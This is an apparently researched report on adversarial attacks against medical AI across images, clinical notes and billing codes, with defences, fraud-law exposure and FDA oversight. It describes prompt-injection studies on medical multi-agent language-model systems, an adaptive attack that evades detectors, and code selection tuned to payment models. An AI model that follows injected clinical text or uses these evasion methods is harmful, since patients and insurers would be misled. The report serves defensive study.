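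Suppose a hospital gains $200,000 by overcharging Medicare $200 on each of 1,000 claims. Triple damages come to $600,000, and the penalties add at least $5 million. If the hospital had to pay the full $5.6 million when caught, the fraud would be profitable on average only if the chance of being caught was below about 3.6%. A smaller settlement would raise this threshold.

The chance of getting caught depends heavily on insiders. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and typically receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, and health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of that year's settlements and judgments. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA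 Tidal Wave* reports that whistleblowers increasingly use AI to search public data for suspicious billing.

The pressure could also ease. The Justice Department has encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more of these suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) describes a constitutional challenge to letting private people bring them. Most trial courts have rejected the challenge, but a federal judge in Florida did not.

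Recent settlements show that providers still face accusations of simply forging diagnosis codes. Complete Health, a primary-care company, agreed to pay $14 million over allegations that it had submitted false codes for three years (Parduhn, *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*, 2026). Monogram Health agreed to pay $2.4 million over similar allegations (Department of Justice, *Medicare Advantage Provider Monogram Health Agrees to Pay $2.4M*, 2026).

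### When selective truth is lawful

A provider who chooses among true codes may avoid this liability, because the law requires a claim to be false or fraudulent. A cautious biller therefore has a reason to prefer true codes, even when false ones would pay more. This protection is incomplete because courts can treat a misleading omission as a falsehood, and private insurers can enforce their contracts. Someone looking for unusual billing, as a whistleblower might, may also notice a hospital that always picks the best-paid combination of true codes.

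Whether accurate codes or notes protect a provider from liability depends on which model they fool. If true codes persuade an insurer's model to approve a claim, the claim may contain no false statement. If a true note tricks a hospital's own coding model into producing a false code, the hospital then submits a false claim. Someone who chose the note's wording for that purpose would know that the claim was false. Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. A hospital that keeps billing from a coding model after repeated warnings about its errors could therefore be liable even if it never tried to fool a model.

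Correcting the model for future patients might not be enough. The Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M* (2026) reports that the foundation settled allegations in October 2026 that included failing to delete false or invalid codes.

Adding computed noise to an image can't be defended as lawful selection. Finlayson and colleagues call it overt fraud in the *Science* article, even though every visible feature of the picture is genuine. The argument from lawful selection therefore suggests that adversarial examples are more likely for codes than for images, although the strongest experimental results are for images.

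### What has to survive inspection

A doctor or auditor may look at the same image as the model, so an attacker has reason to hide any change. If the reviewer never sees the original, the altered image only has to look like a normal scan of that patient, and a faint grain that anyone could spot beside the original might pass. If the hospital keeps a secure original, even an invisible change isn't enough, because a computer can detect it by comparing the files. Gilmer and colleagues looked for an attacker who truly needs the change to be invisible, and medicine offers no clear example either.

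A clinical note has to be plausible. There may be no original text to compare it with, because the doctor can choose the wording while first writing it. In that case, a limit of five changed words has no meaning. A reader will judge whether the note sounds like a doctor's and fits the patient, so a completely rewritten paragraph may raise less suspicion than three strange typos. Most hidden instructions to a language model would make the note implausible.

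For codes, the test is support in the chart. An auditor doesn't ask whether a code looks odd or how many codes have changed, but whether the record justifies each one. Let S be all the codes that an honest coder could defend from the chart, and R the codes that the coding rules require. The biller looks for the set of codes C that brings the highest expected payment, subject to

R ⊆ C ⊆ S.

In words, C must include every required code and no unsupported one. This condition has no perturbation budget, so a biller may replace ten codes if the chart supports all the new ones, but may not add even one false code. A payment model is vulnerable to truthful recoding only if two sets that meet the condition lead to different decisions and the contract justifies only one of those decisions. The doctor who writes the chart affects how much choice the biller has, since detailed findings may leave almost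 none and vague ones can leave a great deal.

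## Tests of defences across images, text and codes

Developers can try to train a model to withstand an attacker's changes if they can specify exactly which changes are permitted. For an X-ray, they can do this with a single number, the largest permitted change per pixel. For a clinical note or billing claim, the permitted changes depend on the patient's chart, which complicates most of the defences that researchers have tried outside imaging.

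### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training searches for the parameters θ that make a model's average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training searches for the parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every training example in the most damaging way:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD against the current model. The program then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats both steps. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

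Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used a variant that minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

The KL term measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the attacker alters the image, and β, which they set at 5, is the weight given to that change. They trained models on five collections of medical images, shrunk to 32 pixels a side, and allowed changes of up to four grey levels. Under a strong combination of attacks, the ordinary models classified at most 0.04% of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained models classified between 57% and 74% correctly, depending on the collection.

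In exchange, they lost 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the classes, for two of the collections.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Bowel tissue, with blur, noise or other corruption | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, with blur, noise or other corruption | 27.7% | 60.9% |

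An experiment by Mouton and colleagues helps explain the loss. They altered each training image until an ordinary model put it in a randomly chosen class, relabelled the image with that class, and trained a new model on the results. To a specialist, the training set would have looked like ordinary images with the wrong labels. Yet the new model correctly classified 59.2% of unaltered tissue images and 81.6% of unaltered chest X-rays, compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. The faint patterns that an attack manipulates therefore carry information about the diagnosis, and a model that learns to ignore them loses that information.

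Adversarial training similarly lowers the accuracy of models for everyday photographs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a related design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues' rule for this assumed that a robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, which these models do not. Let C be the adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered images and R its accuracy on attacked ones. Under their other assumptions, with p the share of images that are attacks and A the ordinary model's accuracy, adversarial training prevents more errors than it causes only if

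p / (1 − p) > (A − C) / R.

For the tissue images, A − C is 12.5 percentage points. With R between 57% and 74%, attacks would have to make up at least 14% to 18% of all images for the defence to be worthwhile. If A − C were only 2 points, the threshold would fall to about 3%, still far more than anyone has observed. Better results on blurred and noisy images might be a stronger reason for a hospital to want such a model, although ordinary training on images of that kind might achieve much the same.

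### From pixels to words and codes

A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, so researchers often prepare altered texts in advance and add them to the training data. Moradi and Samwald did this with their four biomedical language models, whose scores had fallen by about 20 points under attack. The extra training recovered 11.3 points on average. BioBERT, for example, had scored 85.6 out of 100 at judging whether one medical sentence follows from another, and 66.4 under attack. After training on both typos and word replacements, it scored 79.3 under attack and 89.2 on unaltered sentences.

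Performance on unaltered text improved by 2.4 points on average, whereas image models lose accuracy. The altered texts probably served as additional training data. With both kinds of alteration, the gain on unaltered text was largest (3.9 points) for the task with only 675 training examples and smallest (2.3 points) for the one with 190,000. It is unclear whether Moradi and Samwald searched for new edits against the retrained models. If they reused edits found against the original models, new edits would probably do more damage.

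An earlier test on hospital notes was much less encouraging. In *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT model that uses discharge summaries to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Replacing up to 8% of the words lowered its accuracy from 67.2% to 45.0%, and adversarial training raised that only to 46.4%. With up to 4% of the words replaced, the adversarially trained model was slightly less accurate than the undefended one, at 47.1% against 48.3%. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

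Training on altered text also assumes that the original label is still right. One attack on BioBERT changed "acute STEMI" to "severe STEMI". A model trained on that sentence with the original label learns to treat "acute" and "severe" as interchangeable. Training a coding model this way could make it more robust to attacks but less accurate at assigning codes.

This problem is more serious for codes. Adversarial training keeps the label y the same while the attacker changes the input x. SurvAttack, the attack on kidney-injury models, most often added the code for a heart attack. If developers trained a model to give the same prediction with and without that code, it would learn to ignore heart attacks. To avoid this, they would need a list of code changes that clinicians accept as equivalent, which a fair attack on codes also requires.

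Ming and colleagues tried another way to make their classifier of study types ignore irrelevant words, such as the disease that a paper is about. In half of the training papers, they replaced terms such as diseases and drugs with markers for their general type. They also tried domain-adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to predict a paper's subject from the main model's internal features and trains the main model to make those predictions fail. Despite its name, this method does not involve worst-case changes to the input.

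| Training | Correct labels lost on altered papers | F1 on unaltered papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4% | 0.668 |
| Domain-adversarial | 25.3% | 0.671 |
| Masking | 20.6% | 0.668 |
| Both | 19.9% | 0.671 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from masking, which did not reduce performance on unaltered papers. But the alterations followed fixed rules, and an attacker who searched for damaging words might be more effective. Masking also suits this task unusually well. Hiding the name of the disease from a coding model would remove the information it needs to assign the code.

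### Detecting altered images

Another approach adds a detector for altered inputs without changing the model. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the internal features of their image classifiers, the numbers a network computes just before it gives an answer. One detector was trained directly on the features of clean and attacked images. Another used kernel density, which measures how closely an image's features resemble those of clean images in the same class. Against four kinds of attack on eye, chest and skin images, both had an AUC above 98%, where 50% is guessing. Two other detectors were less reliable, with AUCs as low as 65% and 87%. A detector trained on the features from a single kind of attack also detected the other three.

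Ma and colleagues had expected detection to be harder than it was, since similar detectors often score below 80% against some attacks on everyday photographs. In medical images, the attack shifted the network's attention from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, which left unusual features behind. The researchers warned that an attacker might learn to avoid this.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, built such an adaptive attack. They first proved that, in a network with two possible diagnoses, every step of an ordinary attack pushes the features of the next-to-last layer in the same direction. After many steps, the features lie far from those of any normal image. To prevent this, the new attack minimises

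J_attack + Σₗ (λₗ/2) · (fₗ(x) − μₗ)ᵀ Sₗ⁻¹ (fₗ(x) − μₗ).

J_attack is the usual objective, which decreases as the model moves towards the attacker's chosen diagnosis. In each layer l, fₗ(x) stands for the altered image's features, μₗ for the centre of the nearest cluster of normal images with that diagnosis, and Sₗ for the cluster's spread. The added sum grows as the features move away from normal ones, and the weights λₗ set how much each layer counts. The attacker therefore looks for an image that produces the wrong diagnosis and has features typical of that diagnosis in each layer.

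The table shows each detector's AUC against PGD, with a limit of one grey level per pixel.

| Detector | Eye, ordinary PGD | Eye, adaptive PGD | Chest, ordinary PGD | Chest, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4% | 73.4% | 100% | 82.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 4.2% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.6% | 73.2% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 23.1% | 100% | 5.8% |
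| Neural network | 100% | 58.6% | 100% | 33.7% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 61.9% | 35.9% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

The attack still produced the attacker's chosen diagnosis on 99.5% of the eye images and 90.9% of the chest X-rays. An attacker who knew the network's design but not its parameters succeeded less often. With changes limited to four grey levels, the adaptive attack succeeded on 68.2% of eye images and the ordinary one on 83.2%, but most of the detectors still failed. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, a 2023 follow-up, applied the method to three-dimensional scans.

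An AUC near zero means that the detector rated nearly every attacked image as more normal than the clean ones, so a defender could still catch the attacks by flagging images that look too typical. The attacker could then aim for an ordinary distance from the centre of the cluster. A detector's score against attacks that ignore it is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform once attackers knew about it.

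### Checking one part of the record against another

A patient's record usually describes the same illness in several forms, and an attacker may control only one of them. In 2020, Wang and colleagues proposed a detector that compares the discharge summary with 90 vital signs and laboratory values from the last 120 hours in hospital. One network extracts features from the text and another from the measurements. Two more networks, trained only on genuine records, convert both sets of features into a common form. If the distance between the results exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the summary.

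When an attack replaced up to 16% of the words with similar ones, the detector caught just over 60% of the altered summaries and wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean ones. If a hospital checked 10,000 summaries, ten of them altered, the detector would find about six of the ten and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms. Combined with a spelling checker, the detector found almost all typos with almost no false alarms, but the spelling checker helped little against synonyms.

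Wang and colleagues also reversed the model's prediction whenever the detector raised an alarm. This gave an accuracy of about 52% on attacked summaries, which was better than adversarial training but well below the 67.2% on unaltered ones. They assumed that nobody had tampered with the measurements. That is plausible in their example, where the attacker works for an outside dictation company, but less plausible if the attacker is a doctor who can also enter results.

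Consistency checks may work better against a swapped record than against a reworded one. In *SHIFT-M3*, Khan and Siddique (2026) compared two descriptions of the same heart tracing, one written by a language model and one summarized from the clinical report. When they replaced one description with another patient's, their program caught 97.6% of the swaps while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine records. It did equally well when the two patients had matching labels. They designed it for accidental mix-ups, but a clinic that submitted someone else's tracing would create the same kind of mismatch.

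There is less evidence about records made up of codes. Watson and Al Moubayed, who ran the LAVA attack on patients' histories, also tried to detect the altered histories from how each code had influenced the prediction. They report an accuracy of 77% for these records and 88% for attacked chest X-rays.

### Defences against injected text

Defences against prompt injection have to stop a language model from acting on text that it must still read. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) tested such defences on medical multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a language model play different clinicians and discuss a case. The study added one passage arguing for a wrong answer to each of 591 exam questions about patients. Two of the eight attacks gave the model an instruction, and the other six used persuasion, such as a note reporting a consensus among specialists.

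The table gives results for MDAgents, a system built on either of two open models. The attack success rate counts only questions where the system was correct without an attack and switched to the attacker's answer under attack.

| Defence | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: accuracy without attack | Llama: attack success | Llama: accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
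| Warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 90.5% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 90.5% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.3% | 89.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor (removes injected text) | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign (model trained to resist) | not tested | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
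| Check against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Discussion among the agents gave no consistent protection. Every agent reads the same record, so the injected passage can mislead most of them at once. When PromptGuard 2 or DataSentinel flags a record, the system gives no answer, which is a further drawback that the accuracy figures do not reflect.

The last defence in the table, designed by Sakib and colleagues, makes use of something odd about the failures. When a model had followed an injected passage, the researchers asked the same model to compare the passage with the patient's findings, and it rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. The defence turns this comparison into a routine:

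1. A small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A larger model checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgement with the findings and removes those the findings don't support.
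4. The system answers again from what is left.

This costs about $2 per 1,000 records. Attackers who knew about the defence and targeted one of its steps succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. Those who could see each answer and rewrite their passage up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35%, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. A program that resubmits refused requests could get that many tries, though a doctor writing one referral letter rarely would.

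The defence sometimes removes sound advice too. A truthful note pointing to the correct answer raised the Qwen system's accuracy from 89% to 98% without the defence, but only to 93% with it. The defence also treats every finding as true, so it does not stop someone who invents a laboratory result. Exam questions are much shorter than hospital records. The study also does not examine how injected text enters a record, so its success rates apply only once the text is there.

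*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested defences in the software around the model. It compared two versions of a program for writing medical reports with AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. The original version gave a single agent access to all the data and tools. The redesigned version divided the work among several agents, limited the tools each could use, and assembled their instructions on the server, where users couldn't edit them. It also screened incoming text for typical injection phrases. Kearns ran 500 attacks on the two versions, using five small commercial models and invented patients.

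| Attack | Original program | Redesigned program |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in reference records the program looks up | 31% | 10% |
| Text planted in the patient's own record | 42% | 25% |
| Either route, aimed at data theft, misuse of tools or replacing the report | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Text in the patient's record, aimed at changing the diagnosis | 76.7% | 73.3% |

An agent without access to other patients' files can't leak them, whatever instructions an attacker injects. But an agent that writes reports has to be able to state a diagnosis, and 32 of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesigned program changed the COVID-19 result. Two passages that posed as a physician's instructions worked on every model in both versions. The exact percentages are uncertain because Kearns grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results, was the only scorer, and did not test adaptive attacks.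 When not under attack, the redesigned program wrote more accurate reports than the original (86.5% against 72.5%).

Kearns suggests a stronger remedy but did not test it. The software could copy the result from a separate image classifier straight into the finished report, so that no text in the record could change it. This would protect numbers and fixed categories, but not a diagnosis that a doctor has to infer from the whole record.

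### Controls outside the model

For images, Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that hospitals store a fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture. The camera or scanner would compute this short string of characters from the file using a hash function. Changing a single pixel by one grey level produces a completely different string, so an insurer that recomputes the fingerprint will notice even an invisible edit. Unlike a detector, this check doesn't depend on how the attack affects a network, and an adaptive attack can't get around it without breaking the hash function.

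The hospital has to keep each image's fingerprint where an attacker can't replace it, or have the device sign it with a secret key. It also needs the original file, because legitimate cropping or compression changes the fingerprint too. A valid fingerprint proves only that nobody has edited the file since capture. The fingerprint would still be valid if an eye doctor stuck a patterned patch to the camera lens, or if a dermatologist tilted the camera or photographed somebody else's mole.

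This limitation matters much more for notes and claims, because their authors are the most likely attackers. A fingerprint of a signed note would reveal that an intruder had later inserted a command for a language model. It would not detect a command that was already in a referral letter when it arrived, or misleading words that a doctor chose while writing. A fingerprint of a finished claim would also miss misleading codes that the biller had already picked.

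Insurers rely partly on rules about which codes belong together. Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative, for example, lists pairs of procedure codes that a provider should not normally bill for the same patient on the same day. Rules about a patient's history could catch some of the altered records from the experiments, such as MedAttacker's published example, in which alcohol dependence "in remission" comes before two visits for active alcohol abuse. SurvAttack would be harder to catch because it adds codes that often occur together. Such rules can't identify a misleading selection of true codes, since true codes rarely contradict one another.

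Chart audits are better at finding false codes. If an insurer audits a random share s of claims and a hospital submits k claims with false codes, the chance that at least one of them comes up for audit is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If 1% of claims are audited at random, the chance that at least one of 200 false claims is audited is 87%. An auditor who finds one can then examine the rest, so audits are a threat to anyone who uses the same false code many times. They are a much weaker defence against a single altered request, and they offer no defence against a misleading selection of true codes unless the auditor also runs the payment model on the alternatives.

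The protection human review offers depends on what the reviewer sees. A radiologist who reads the X-ray before seeing the model's answer can catch an error caused by invisible noise. Hauke and colleagues' test with two physicians showed that a person who checks a summary without opening the letter behind it adds little protection. Reading every source in full would use up much of the time the software saves, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and for cases where two parts of the record disagree.

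### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates disease-detecting image classifiers as medical devices. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, the maker of a device that can connect to the internet must list the device's software components and show how it will find and fix security weaknesses. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity also recommends modelling threats, protecting the integrity of data and testing the device against intruders.

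The agency addressed adversarial examples more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The draft lists threats that manufacturers should consider, including data poisoning, model theft and "model evasion", in which someone crafts or modifies inputs to make a model misclassify them. It also recommends testing how the device handles malformed inputs. But guidance is not binding, and the draft sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack. A manufacturer could therefore follow it by testing a device against a much weaker attack than the adaptive one by Yao and colleagues.

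Coding and claims software generally falls outside these requirements. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as software that processes claims and billing information, is not a device. An insurer's payment model usually isn't a device either, because it isn't meant to diagnose or treat anyone. If one product reads X-rays and also suggests billing codes, the FDA can regulate the first function without reviewing the second.

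The same law may or may not cover language models that read records. It excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals. It is debatable whether a chart summary meets the first condition when its main purpose is to spare the doctor from reading the chart.
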